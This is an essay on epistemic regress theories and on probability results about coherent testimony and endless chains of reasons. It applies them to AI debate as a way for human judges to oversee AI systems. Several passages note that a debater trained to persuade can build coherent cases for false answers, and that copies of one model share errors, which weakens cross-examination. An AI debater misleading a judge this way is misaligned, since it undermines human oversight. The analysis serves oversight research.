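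A foundationalist of this kind would let a debate stop at a claim that the judge has good but not conclusive reason to accept, and would let the opponent reopen the debate with new evidence. A reliabilist would also want to know how often the judge is right about claims of that sort. Both would want the judge to check the last inference as well as the last claim. Otherwise, a debate about Fred could end with a line on his palm that the judge can clearly see but that doesn't support the conclusion.

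### Sellars's dilemma and BonJour's version

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. One form of this myth is the idea that experience supplies knowledge that presupposes no other knowledge and is the final court of appeal for every factual claim.

One of his targets was the theory of sense data. According to this theory, a person who looks at a ripe tomato is directly aware of a red patch, and knowledge of the tomato rests on this awareness. Sellars objected that a patch is a thing, whereas what people know are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. Being aware of the patch is therefore not yet knowing anything. Being aware that the patch is red is knowledge, but it requires the ability to classify things as red, and people have to learn that. Sellars put the difficulty as three statements that cannot all be true:

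- A: If someone senses a red patch, that person knows without inference that the patch is red.
- B: People do not have to acquire the ability to sense.
- C: People do have to acquire the ability to know that something is of a certain kind.

Any two of these rule out the third. A newborn baby has sensations, which supports B, but has not learned to classify colours, which supports C. If B and C are both true, A is false, and a sensation may help produce knowledge but is not itself knowledge. A defender of sense data could give up B instead, but "sensing" would then no longer cover ordinary pains and itches. Giving up C would contradict what most empiricists believe about how people learn concepts.

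Laurence BonJour turned this into a general dilemma for foundationalism, most fully in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). An experience either presents things as being a certain way or does not. If it does, it might be wrong, so it needs its own justification. If it does not, it needs no justification but gives no reason to believe one thing rather than another.

In the game where debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, the green pixel that ends the dispute is neither true nor false. The judge's belief that the pixel is green can serve as a reason, but that belief could be mistaken, for example because the surrounding colours affect how the pixel looks.

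BonJour's second argument addresses foundationalists who say that a belief is basic because it has some feature X, such as being about the believer's own present experience. BonJour held that this justifies the believer only if the believer has access to the fact that the belief has X and the fact that beliefs with X are likely to be true. The supposedly basic belief then depends on two others.

Foundationalists reply that this second argument would also defeat coherentism. If X is "belonging to a coherent system", a coherentist needs the same two further beliefs, and the regress starts again. This suggests that the access requirement is too strong, and reliabilists reject it altogether. Others say that BonJour confused being justified with being justified in believing that one is justified, since a person can have the first without the second.

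The original dilemma needs a different answer. Richard Fumerton, and later BonJour himself, argued that a belief such as "I have a headache" is justified when the person is directly aware of three things together: the headache, the thought that they have one, and the fact that the thought fits the headache. Awareness of the headache alone would not be enough, as Sellars said, but awareness of all three seems to be. Timothy McGrew suggested that the experience can be part of the belief itself, as in "I am experiencing *this*". Such a belief can hardly be false, but it conveys almost nothing about what the experience is like. Both replies work best for a person's own sensations, so they offer little help to a judge who has to decide about buoyancy or sabotage.

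Klein again challenges foundationalism by asking whether the feature X that makes a belief basic also makes it more likely to be true. If the answer is "no" or "I don't know", the believer's right to rely on the belief is in doubt. If the answer is "yes", the believer has given a further reason and the regress continues. Klein imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who treats beliefs formed on Wednesdays as basic. Nobody holds this view, because there is no reason to think such beliefs are especially likely to be true. Klein answers the charge that he has confused two levels by saying that once a person has raised and understood the question, their entitlement to keep believing is at stake. This reply is more persuasive about a debate, where an opponent does ask the question, than about a child who sees milk on a table.

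*Three Arguments Against Foundationalism* quotes Klein (1999), who accuses foundationalists of "accepting an arbitrary reason at the base". Foundationalists can answer that a belief need not be arbitrary just because no further belief supports it, since an experience or a reliable process may still favour it over its rivals.

McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars's target was traditional empiricism, not empiricism in general. Sellars accepted that people make observation reports, such as "This is green", without inferring them from anything. He held that such a report has authority because people reliably make it when something green is present, and that the person making it must know this. Otherwise the report would be like a thermometer reading, correct but not an expression of knowledge. So a report that isn't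 inferred from anything can still presuppose a great deal of other knowledge.

On this view, a debate can end at an observation if the judge knows enough about the conditions in which it was made. An opponent could legitimately ask about the lighting or the camera, but having to answer those questions would not show that the observation was a bad place to stop.

### Coherence as a property of a whole system

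In 1932 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can never put the ship in dry dock and start again from the keel. Likewise, people can question any belief, but only by relying on other beliefs for the time being.

BonJour's 1985 theory explains how such a ship could stay afloat: the coherence of the whole system justifies the beliefs in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, BonJour's test of coherence had five parts:

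- The system must be logically consistent.
- It should also be probabilistically consistent. It should not, for instance, contain both a belief and the further belief that the first is very unlikely to be true.
- The more inferential connections there are between its beliefs, and the stronger they are, the better.
- It should not split into parts that have little to do with each other.
- It should contain few unexplained anomalies.

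BonJour did not say how to weigh these criteria against one another. If one system had more connections and another had fewer anomalies, the test would not determine which was more coherent overall. Counting connections also favours large systems just because they are large, though dividing by the number of beliefs would help. Another problem is that a belief can belong to a very coherent system without fitting with the other beliefs in it, and membership alone should not make it justified.

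Keith Lehrer's coherence theory is the closest to debate. Lehrer imagines a critic who raises every objection to something a person accepts, including objections to the person's reliability. If the person says they see a tree, the critic may suggest that they are hallucinating, or that they could not tell if they were. The claim coheres with what the person accepts if they can meet all the objections. An AI debater could play the critic, but a real opponent finds only some of the possible objections, and a debate allows only a limited number of statements.

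### Coherent systems that are false

The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it doesn't connect them to the world. A careful novelist can make hundreds of invented details support one another. The related rival-systems objection is that any coherent system could have equally coherent rivals that contradict it. The novelist could write a second ending with a different murderer and adjust the clues to match. If coherence were enough, a person who believed either version would be justified.

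BonJour's answer was to require observational input. Some beliefs come to people without being inferred or chosen, as when someone looks up and finds themselves believing that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour called these cognitively spontaneous beliefs. He held that a system of beliefs can justify beliefs about the world only if it treats a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs as highly reliable. The system then has to accommodate new spontaneous beliefs as they arrive. An invented system should soon conflict with them, so if a system stays coherent for a long time while taking them in, BonJour argued, the best explanation is that it is roughly true.

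This is a serious answer to the objection about novels, because a novelist never has to accommodate facts they didn't choose. But the theory may no longer be purely coherentist. If spontaneous beliefs have some credibility apart from how they fit together, the theory is a weak form of foundationalism. If they have none, it is hard to see why agreement among them should be evidence that they are true. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among witnesses supports a story only if each witness is at least slightly credible alone. BonJour denied this, but on the usual assumptions probability theory supports Lewis.

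Hasan extends the isolation objection, arguing that if a coherentist adds beliefs about how reliable perception is, these are just more beliefs and leave the system no better connected to the world. BonJour also requires people to have access to what justifies their beliefs. If that is coherence, they would need access to it, but hardly anyone could survey all their beliefs and check how well they fit together. BonJour therefore had to presume that people have a roughly correct grasp of what they believe.

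BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in papers of 1989 and 1999, then defended foundationalism with the reply about direct awareness described above. His change of mind shows how hard it is to defend the strong claim that coherence can justify beliefs that have no other support. It does not undermine the weaker claim that coherence adds to the support beliefs already have.

A coherentist would want the judge to end a debate by comparing two whole accounts instead of ruling on one last claim. The judge would need some observations that neither debater had selected, because otherwise each debater could present a coherent account by leaving out whatever did not fit. A debate that follows a single path through the argument does not show the judge either account as a whole.

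### Klein's two principles

Klein's case for infinitism rests on two principles from *Human Knowledge and the Infinite Regress of Reasons* (1999). They use the notion of evidential ancestry. The ancestry of a claim for a person is made up of the person's reasons for it, the reasons for those reasons, and so on back. The principles can be stated as follows:

- **Avoiding circularity.** If S has a justification for x, then no claim in the ancestry of x for S has x in its own ancestry for S.
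- **Avoiding arbitrariness.** If S has a justification for x, then a reason r₁ for x is available to S, a reason r₂ for r₁ is available to S, and so on without end.

Coherentists who allow circles violate the first principle, and foundationalists violate the second. Together the principles entail that reasons form an infinite series. The second requires a further reason for every reason in the series, and the first forbids any of them from recurring as a reason for itself. A finite stock of claims would eventually force a repetition, so the series must contain infinitely many different claims.

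Such a series is easy to construct, which leads to an objection that Klein discusses. Let P be any claim and let Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on be unrelated claims. P follows from "P and Q₁", which follows from "P and Q₁ and Q₂", and so on forever, without any claim repeating. But the same method works for the denial of P, so if an endless series were enough, both P and its denial would be justified. Klein agrees that it is not enough, and says the reasons must also be available to the person and properly connected to what the person already believes.

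The availability requirement also helps Klein answer Aristotle's complaint that nobody can get through an infinite series, since the further reasons need only be available. Klein distinguishes between a claim being justified for someone and that person believing it with justification. A claim can be completely justified if a suitable endless path of reasons exists. A person's belief is justified only as far as they have followed that path, so no belief is ever completely justified. Knowledge requires "enough" reasons, and Klein says how many are enough depends on the context, but leaves a full account for elsewhere.

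A second objection is that inference only passes justification along, so an endless chain of inferences would have none to pass. If P is justified provided that Q is, and Q provided that R is, then something must be justified unconditionally. Critics compare this with value, arguing that if everything were good only as a means to something else, nothing would be good at all.

Klein rejects the comparison because he thinks that finding and giving a reason creates a new kind of warrant, rather than merely passing justification on. In his view, a belief can gain some warrant even from a reason that was not reliably formed and that the believer has no reason to think true. The belief would still fall well short of knowledge, because the reason's unreliable origin would be a defeater.

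In an example of Hasan's, a man over six feet tall believes that aliens have abducted him, and his reason is that they have abducted everyone over six feet tall. On Klein's account, he is a little better justified than if he had offered no reason, which is hard to accept. Hasan also objects more generally that an infinite series of beliefs may be as arbitrary as a single belief, since the length of the series doesn't make any of its members more likely to be true. Infinitists can require that the reasons tend to be true, or that reliable processes produced them, and Klein does say that knowledge requires properly caused beliefs. But then most of the connection with truth comes from these requirements rather than from the endless series.

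An infinitist would treat every stopping point in a debate as provisional. The judge would stop when another reason would add too little to be worth the time, and could reopen the question later. The judge would need a standard for when the reasons given are enough that does not depend on how many there are, because either debater could keep adding more indefinitely with the recipe above.

### Haack's crossword

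Susan Haack's theory, foundherentism, combines elements of foundationalism and coherentism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it draws on an analogy with solving a crossword. The clues correspond to experience, and the entries already in the grid correspond to a person's other beliefs.

A three-letter crossword entry with the clue "Domestic animal" could be CAT, COW, DOG or PIG. One crossing entry, "Young bear", starts from its first square, and another, "Light brown", starts from its third. Their answers, CUB and TAN, supply a C and a T, so the entry is CAT. The solver is now more confident of CAT than the clue alone would allow, and a little more confident of CUB and TAN.

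The entries support each other, but this circle is harmless because each entry also has its own clue. Haack requires that, in working out how far CUB supports CAT, the solver count only the support CUB has apart from CAT. A solver who ignored the clues could fill the grid in many different ways with words that all cross correctly. These are the isolation and rival-systems objections again, and requiring entries to fit their clues answers both.

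Foundationalists may reply that a clue is just a weak foundation. Haack disagrees with traditional foundationalism about the direction of support, denying that there must be basic beliefs that give support but never receive it. Sellars's dilemma also remains. Unlike a crossword clue, an experience is not already in words, so Haack still has to explain how it can count for one belief and against another.

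Haack's model, unlike Aristotle's, would let a debate return to an earlier claim. The judge would have to be able to read at least some of the clues directly, and to ask how secure each claim in the loop would be without the disputed one. A debate could then reasonably end with several partly checkable claims that fit together, even if none settled the matter alone.

### The default-and-challenge view

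Michael Williams questions the demand for grounds that starts the regress. *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) contrasts the view that a person must have grounds for a belief before being entitled to hold it with the view that a person is entitled to a belief by default and loses that entitlement only if someone gives a good reason for doubt. Williams compares the second view to the presumption of innocence in law.

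On the second picture, a speaker does not always have to answer a bare "How do you know?" If challengers also need reasons, they have to say what might be wrong, and others can then challenge their claims. Sextus's three ways of attacking an answer all depend on the speaker being obliged to defend it, so they do not apply until someone raises a specific doubt.

Klein objects that what people take for granted varies with time and circumstances. A group's agreement not to question a claim does not show that the claim is true. If two people take opposite claims for granted, each can call the other's doubts unreasonable. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), Rescorla defends the view that no assertion is exempt from challenge and answers several objections to it.

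These objections are weaker against claims accepted by default in a debate, because a well-informed opponent is rewarded for finding faults in them. In everyday life, a claim may stand because nobody has bothered to question it. Even in a debate, though, a faulty claim will stand if the fault is infeasible to find.

Under the default-and-challenge view, a debate can stop at any claim the opponent can't specifically object to, even if the judge can't check it. This requires a burden-of-proof rule that determines which claims are accepted until challenged. Without one, a debater could put the weakest part of a case wherever objections were hardest to find.

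### The regress in conversation

Rescorla distinguishes the regress in conversation from the regress in belief. A perception can justify a belief, but people cannot share a perception with someone else, so an unending series of challenges does not show whether the belief is justified.

The regress in conversation can seem unstoppable because people usually assume that an assertion can only be defended with another assertion. Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, disagrees. If someone doubts that a pocket watch is broken, its owner can show them the cracked dial. The watch is then the owner's reason, and because it isn't an assertion, nobody can ask whether it is true. Bronner also retells a story that Rescorla uses about the pianist Edward Steuermann. A man told Steuermann that he had written an essay arguing that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did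 so himself, and the man called him a liar. Steuermann could have ended the argument by playing a twelve-tone piece from memory.

This works for claims that people can settle with their senses. It doesn't work as well in mathematics, where drawing attention to premises usually amounts to asserting them. Bronner also points out that someone shown the watch can't ask whether the watch is true, but can ask why it is relevant. If someone defends a forecast of rain by citing the weatherman, a critic may ask why the weatherman's opinion matters, and then why his training matters. Showing the critic another object doesn't end the questions, because the critic can ask why that object is relevant too. The dispute over Fred's palm is similar, since everyone can see the line and they disagree only about what it proves.

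Others accept the regress in conversation but deny that it is a problem. *The Regress Challenge, Infinitism and Rational Dialectics* (Inusah 2020) argues that infinitism answers this regress better than rival views do. In a talk summarised in The Non Sequitur's blog post *OSSA Day 3*, Frank Zenker worries about what role Rescorla's view leaves for truth. If speakers choose reasons because a particular community accepts them, an argument can win agreement without any connection to the facts. Rescorla can say that the connection comes from the foundations of people's beliefs, but a judge who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell whether it exists.

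On Rescorla's view, a debate may have to stop while a further challenge would still be legitimate. The rules must therefore set the stopping point, and the judge needs grounds for the last claim that don't depend on what the debaters say about it. Bronner's examples suggest that a photograph, a measurement or a test result could provide those grounds if the debaters can show it to the judge. When a debate is conducted entirely in words, about material the judge cannot inspect, the debaters can defend a claim only by making further assertions.

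## Probability results on coherent webs and endless chains

A debater who has no evidence to show the judge can only add more claims, which may support one another or form an endless chain. If we specify how reliable each claim is and how the claims depend on one another, we can use probability theory to calculate how confident the judge should be in the conclusion. Philosophers accept the calculations but disagree about whether the assumptions behind them capture what coherence and justification are.

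In this section, P(A) means the probability of A, and P(A | E) means the probability of A given E.

### Agreeing witnesses

In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. One report might do little to confirm the story. But if the witnesses were not telling the truth, their agreement would be very unlikely, because each could have told any of a huge number of other false stories. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing repeatedly from a very large number of marbles and getting the only white one every time.

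Lewis thought that each report also needs some credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed, because he thought that even if the witnesses were habitual liars, truth-telling would be the only available explanation once enough of them independently agreed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the dispute as the question of whether three conditions can hold together. Let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true.

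- **Independence.** Once it is settled whether A is true, one witness's report makes no difference to the chance that the other will report A.
- **No individual credibility.** P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- **Justification by coherence.** P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement among independent reports cannot make a claim more probable if each report alone leaves the claim's probability unchanged, and the philosopher Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The reasoning is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the probability that a claim A is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report E multiplies these odds by P(E | A) / P(E | not A), which compares how likely the report is if A is true with how likely it is if A is false. If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, this ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply,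 and any number of 1s multiplied together is 1, so the reports together also leave the probability of A unchanged.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1, so the odds are 1 to 9. Ten witnesses each say yes with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table shows what the judge should believe if all ten say yes.

| The ten witnesses | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
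|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7 | 0.87 |
| One witness and nine copies | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Independent, but no better than chance | 1 | 0.10 |

Six independent witnesses are enough to make the claim more likely than not. The nine copies add no evidence to the first witness's testimony, because they would have repeated whatever that witness said.

Even a small suspicion of copying makes the witnesses' agreement much weaker evidence. If there is a 1% chance that nine of the witnesses copied the first, ten yeses raise the probability of the claim only to about 0.25, instead of 0.87. Ten independent witnesses of this quality rarely all say yes, whereas copies always agree, so unanimity is a sign of copying. In this example, it raises the probability of copying from 1% to about 86%.

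BonJour's liars are consistent with the theorem, because reports from witnesses who are usually wrong can still carry information. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. The chance that a witness names Smith is 0.2 if Smith is guilty and about 0.09 if someone else is. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.2, three raise it to 0.56, and ten raise it to more than 0.99. Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, suggests that BonJour meant witnesses like these, who are no more likely to be right than wrong, in which case BonJour and Lewis could both be correct about the witnesses.

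A witness whose report carries no information would have to be much worse. If there are ten suspects and each witness either always lies or always tells the truth, such a witness must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Twenty of them could all name Smith and the probability of Smith's guilt would stay at 0.1. If the judge instead thinks each witness is equally likely to be either, a single report naming Smith raises that probability to 0.5.

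Roche uses this result to defend coherentism. He thinks a fair test of coherentism starts from ignorance about whether a person's beliefs are reliable, and doubts that the theory should have to work when they are probably unreliable. Olsson objects that this ignorance gives each belief some credibility before anyone considers coherence, which BonJour had denied. Roche answers that credibility in the statistical sense differs from justification. In an example adapted from BonJour, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the President is in New York but has no reason to trust his clairvoyance. His belief is good evidence of where the President is, but a coherentist can still deny that Norman is justified in holding it. Credibility in the statistical sense matters most to a debate judge, who has to decide how much a statement should count.

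### More coherent but less probable

So far the witnesses have all made the same claim, but the claims in a debater's case differ, and the judge may have to compare two whole cases. The infinitist Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the more coherent of two sets of claims can be less probable. In a simplified version of their example, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. But the three claims cannot be more probable than the first two alone, because each added claim could be false. If 2% of the animals that Tweety might be are flightless birds and 1% are penguins, adding Rick's claim halves the probability that everything said is true.

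Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out that this leaves out the fact that three people made the reports, which is itself evidence. If Rick is a separate source, his report is a reason to believe the claim about the penguin. They gave a case in which the larger and more coherent set was also more probable once the calculation included every report.

Their correction helps a debater less. The debater who mentions the penguin is usually the one who needed to reconcile the other two claims. If that debater would have offered some explanation whether or not it was true, offering it isn't evidence that it is true, and Klein and Warfield's original point applies. Adding the explanation makes the case more coherent but lowers the probability that all of it is true.

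Bovens and Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that the difficulty does not come from measuring coherence badly. No measure based only on the probabilities of the claims guarantees that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, even if the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. One well-known measure, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability they would have of both being true if they were unrelated:

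P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

By this measure, agreement on something improbable is more coherent than agreement on something likely. Two witnesses who pick the same person score 100 if there are 100 suspects and 10 if there are ten. Suppose each witness has a certain chance of knowing who did it, and otherwise names a suspect at random. The probability that they are right is then as follows.

| Suspects | Coherence score | If each witness has a 20% chance of knowing | If each has a 1% chance of knowing |
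|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

The more coherent pair is more likely to be right if the witnesses are fairly well informed, and less likely if they are barely informed. A judge who knows only how well the reports fit together cannot tell which case applies.

Bovens and Hartmann used a similar reversal, with two sets of three claims for which the more probable set depends on how reliable the sources are. Whichever set a coherence measure ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. But in computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the set ranked more coherent was also more probable in most cases for almost all the established measures. Coherence can therefore still serve as a rule of thumb when the sources are independent and credible.

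### Coherentist replies

Huemer later decided that his 1997 proof had assumed too much. Huemer (2007), in *Weak Bayesian Coherentism*, derived a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still raise a probability between them. Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, gives the condition as

P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A)

Once the first witness has reported A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

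Suppose that when A is true, two witnesses always give the same answer, yes half the time and no half the time. When A is false, each answers by tossing a separate fair coin. One yes is no evidence about A, because its probability is 0.5 whether A is true or false. Two yeses double the odds on A, but so do two noes, so the witnesses would also support A by both failing to assert it. Huemer shows that his condition always has this odd consequence if each report alone is no evidence about A.

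Huemer's solution is to count a report as worthless alone if it doesn't change the probability of A when the other witness fails to back it up. All the coherentist's conditions can then be true together, without the odd consequence. But this concedes most of what Lewis wanted, because if two yeses support A and a yes without a second leaves the probability of A unchanged, the first yes must already raise that probability a little before anyone hears from the second witness. Huemer concludes that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, though he still finds it implausible for other reasons. In an earlier review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) also noted that it is unclear how a coherentist could justify assuming that witnesses are more likely to agree on truths than on falsehoods.

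Huemer's reply to the results about measures is stronger. Two witnesses who each tell the same story make it more coherent than one witness who tells it twice, at least in any useful sense. The claims are identical in both cases, so coherence must depend partly on their sources as well as their content. Huemer also argues that a fair comparison between two sets of claims should keep the initial probability of each claim the same. That would rule out the comparison between ten and 100 suspects, because a claim that names one suspect out of 100 is initially less probable than a claim that names one out of ten.

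In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Ted Poston (2021) disputes the lesson that philosophers drew from the original theorem. He describes seeing an odd shadow one night in his young son's bedroom. A day later the boy came out saying something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended to see animals, so Poston had ignored each event. The three events together led him to search the room, and he found a snake. Poston argues that noticing how reports fit together can turn something that seemed irrelevant into evidence, and the theorem does not require a person to have given each report some weight beforehand.

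This explains well how people notice evidence. But once Poston had noticed the pattern, each event did count a little in favour of a snake, as the theorem requires when the reports are independent. It also mattered that nobody had arranged the shadow and the children's remarks to fit together.

Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, finds that the impossibility results also do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Two witnesses to a robbery might both mention a broken umbrella that nobody had asked about. Such agreement supports their accounts only if the witnesses did not get the detail from each other, and a single author writing every statement can include the same detail in all of them.

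### When one debater writes the whole case

An AI debater often writes every sub-claim in its own case. When it does, it counts as one witness in the calculation, however many claims it makes. If the debater is slightly more likely to defend true answers than false ones, the judge in the earlier example could raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.14. Nine more sub-claims that fit the first would not change it further if the debater would have made them fit whether or not the answer was true.

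Training could make matters worse, because it rewards a debater for persuading judges. Suppose a skilled debater can produce a coherent case 95% of the time when its answer is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Finding the case coherent then raises the probability that the answer is true only from 0.1 to 0.105. An incoherent case would be more informative, because it is twice as likely when the answer is false as when it is true. Experiments with jurors bear on whether people discount a coherent story in this way.

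Quoting other people's evidence helps, but the debater still chooses what to quote. Suppose there are 25 independent witnesses, each as reliable as before, and the debater has to find ten who say yes. If the claim is true, the debater will succeed about 99% of the time. If it is false, ten of the 25 will still say yes on average, and the debater will succeed about 58% of the time. Finding ten therefore raises the probability of the claim only from 0.1 to 0.16, even though each witness is independent and somewhat reliable. This is a strong reason to have an opponent, who can call the other 15 witnesses and undo the effect of the selection.

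If both debaters are copies of one model and share an error, one conceding the other's point adds no independent evidence for it. Shared errors also limit cross-examination that relies on questioning separate copies of a debater. Copies that cannot see each other's answers may contradict one another about details the debater invented on the spot, but they will agree about a falsehood they all learned in training.

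An ungrounded web of claims deserves belief only to the extent that the claims are credible on their own and come from independent sources.

### Lewis's argument against endless chains

Lewis also thought that chains of probable reasons had to end in something certain. "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," he wrote in 1946. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, disagreed and described human knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". The two argued about it from 1930 until 1952, as *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) recounts.

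Lewis argued that an endless chain of reasons drives every probability to zero, but his calculation leaves out the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. For example, a patient may have an infection even if the test that suggested it was faulty. Lewis's calculation only multiplies the probabilities along the chain. If each claim is 90% likely given its reason, the result is 0.81 after two steps, 0.35 after ten and almost nothing after 50.

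Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book. Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter the following March, and Russell admitted it within a month. Lewis accepted that the omitted term existed but doubted that it would help, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain could give any probability other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg answer the challenge.

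### How the end point loses its weight

Let P be the probability of a claim and P′ the probability of the reason for it. Let a be the probability of the claim if the reason is true, and b its probability if the reason is false. The claim can be true in either case, so

P = aP′ + b(1 − P′) = b + (a − b)P′

The reason has a reason of its own, with probability P″. If a and b are the same at every step, then P′ = b + (a − b)P″, and substituting this into the first equation gives

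P = b + b(a − b) + (a − b)²P″

After n steps, the probability of the last reason is multiplied by (a − b)ⁿ. If a reason makes its claim more likely without settling it, a − b lies between 0 and 1, so this factor shrinks towards zero as the chain grows. The remaining terms add up to

L = b / (1 − a + b)

This is the limit, the probability of the claim if the chain never ends. As the chain gets longer, the end point has less influence on the claim's probability, an effect Atkinson and Peijnenburg call fading foundations. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the limit is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, and the end point's influence shrinks as follows.

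| Steps to the end point | Weight of the end point | Claim's probability if the end point is certainly true | Claim's probability if it is certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A judge who checks the claim at the end of a ten-step chain like this learns very little about the conclusion. The chain does give the conclusion a definite probability, as Reichenbach believed, but a probability of 0.5 doesn't help the judge decide who won the debate.

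Other values of a and b give more useful limits. Atkinson and Peijnenburg imagine a bacterium, Barbara, that may have inherited a trait from her mother, who may have inherited it from hers, and so on. If a daughter has the trait with probability 0.99 when her mother has it and 0.04 when her mother doesn't, the limit is 0.8. Roche's review of *Fading Foundations* compares a chain of three such bacteria with a chain of 100. Lowering the earliest bacterium's probability of having the trait from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the last one's from 0.890 to 0.168 in the short chain, but only from 0.801 to 0.796 in the long one.

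At the limit, the odds on a claim are b/(1 − a), where b is how often the claim is true without its reason and 1 − a is how often it is false despite its reason. If b for the bacteria falls from 0.04 to 0.02, the odds drop from 4:1 to 2:1. A debater naturally talks about a, the support that the reason gives, but a judge would also need to ask about b, which Lewis and Russell both forgot.

The same equation applies to a circle in which A supports B, B supports C and C supports A. If a and b are the same at each step, all three claims must have probability L. But if each claim is exactly equivalent to the next, so that a = 1 and b = 0, the equation becomes P = P, which any probability satisfies. This is Aristotle's objection to circular proof in numerical form. The objection doesn't apply to circles of uncertain support, although the values of a and b still need a source.

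### Strict deductions and uncertain chains

When a = 1 and b = 0, a − b is 1, so the last claim in the chain keeps its full weight however long the chain is. The conclusion is exactly as probable as that last claim, and checking the last claim is enough to check the conclusion.

Most deductions are less tight, because a conclusion can be true even though a premise is false. The probability of the conclusion when the premise is false, b, is then above 0, and a finite chain can weaken the weight of its end point. But Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that an endless chain of deductions cannot have the same positive b at every step. Every claim in the chain would then have zero chance of being false, which would leave b undefined. So b must shrink towards zero faster than 1/n at the nth step, and some of the end point's weight then never fades. Chains whose steps come close to strict equivalence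 fast enough behave similarly. In one of their examples, as the number of steps grows without limit, the probability of the conclusion approaches 3/8 plus half the probability of the end point.

The conclusion of a strict deduction therefore depends on its leaves, the claims that the debate does not break down further. This favours debate in subjects like mathematics, where the judge's check of a leaf can fully affect the answer to the original question. A mistake at a leaf can affect the answer just as much, which is one reason to want stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change because of small errors in a few sub-claims.

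An uncertain chain can stop before it reaches a checkable claim, with a known limit on the error. *Conditionals All The Way Down*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a passenger who wonders whether the driver ahead will turn off the road:

1. The chance of turning is 50% if there are cherry blossoms to see and 25% if there are none. It must therefore be between 25% and 50%.
2. The chance of blossoms is 5% if the city has cut down the trees and 70% if it has not. This narrows the chance of turning to between about 26% and 43%.
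3. The chance that the city cut them down is 80% if a construction company won an appeal and 10% if it lost. The range is now about 30% to 41%.

The passenger knows nothing about the appeal, but has a fair idea of what the driver will do. Each step multiplies the width of the range by the difference between its two conditional probabilities. Narrowing the range to less than one percentage point takes 21 steps if the difference is always 0.8, and 90 steps if it is always 0.95, as it is for the bacteria.

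An infinitist judge could use this to decide when enough reasons have been given. Klein leaves the stopping point to the context, and another philosopher, Nicholas Rescher, would stop when the next reason is plain enough. Atkinson and Peijnenburg would instead decide in advance how accurate the answer must be, and stop when further reasons could not change it by more than that. An obvious claim far down the chain may not be worth stating, but a doubtful one near the conclusion may matter a great deal.

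Atkinson and Peijnenburg also use the rule to answer Michael Bergmann, who argued that Klein must either require people to hold infinitely many beliefs or let a justified belief rest on an unjustified one. They reply that in a long uncertain chain, it makes almost no difference whether the last belief is justified.

### Where the conditional probabilities come from

Every step needs two conditional probabilities, and a challenger can ask for the reasons behind them. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples do not show that an endless series justifies any belief, given the grounds on which people would hold the beliefs involved. *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* also argues that they fail to address the traditional regress problem.

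In the example of Barbara the bacterium, nobody needs to know anything about her first ancestor, but someone has to know that 99% of daughters inherit the trait, and people learn that by testing bacteria. The chain still has a foundation, but that foundation is the evidence for each step, not knowledge of the first ancestor.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg raise this problem themselves. They ask what distinguishes their reasoning from fiction or "the machinations of a liar", and answer that their conditional probabilities come from observation and experiment. Roche accepts this answer but says it means they have shown only how to get more justification from justification that people already have. This seems right, and it makes the result less useful to an infinitist than to someone who already trusts some measurements.

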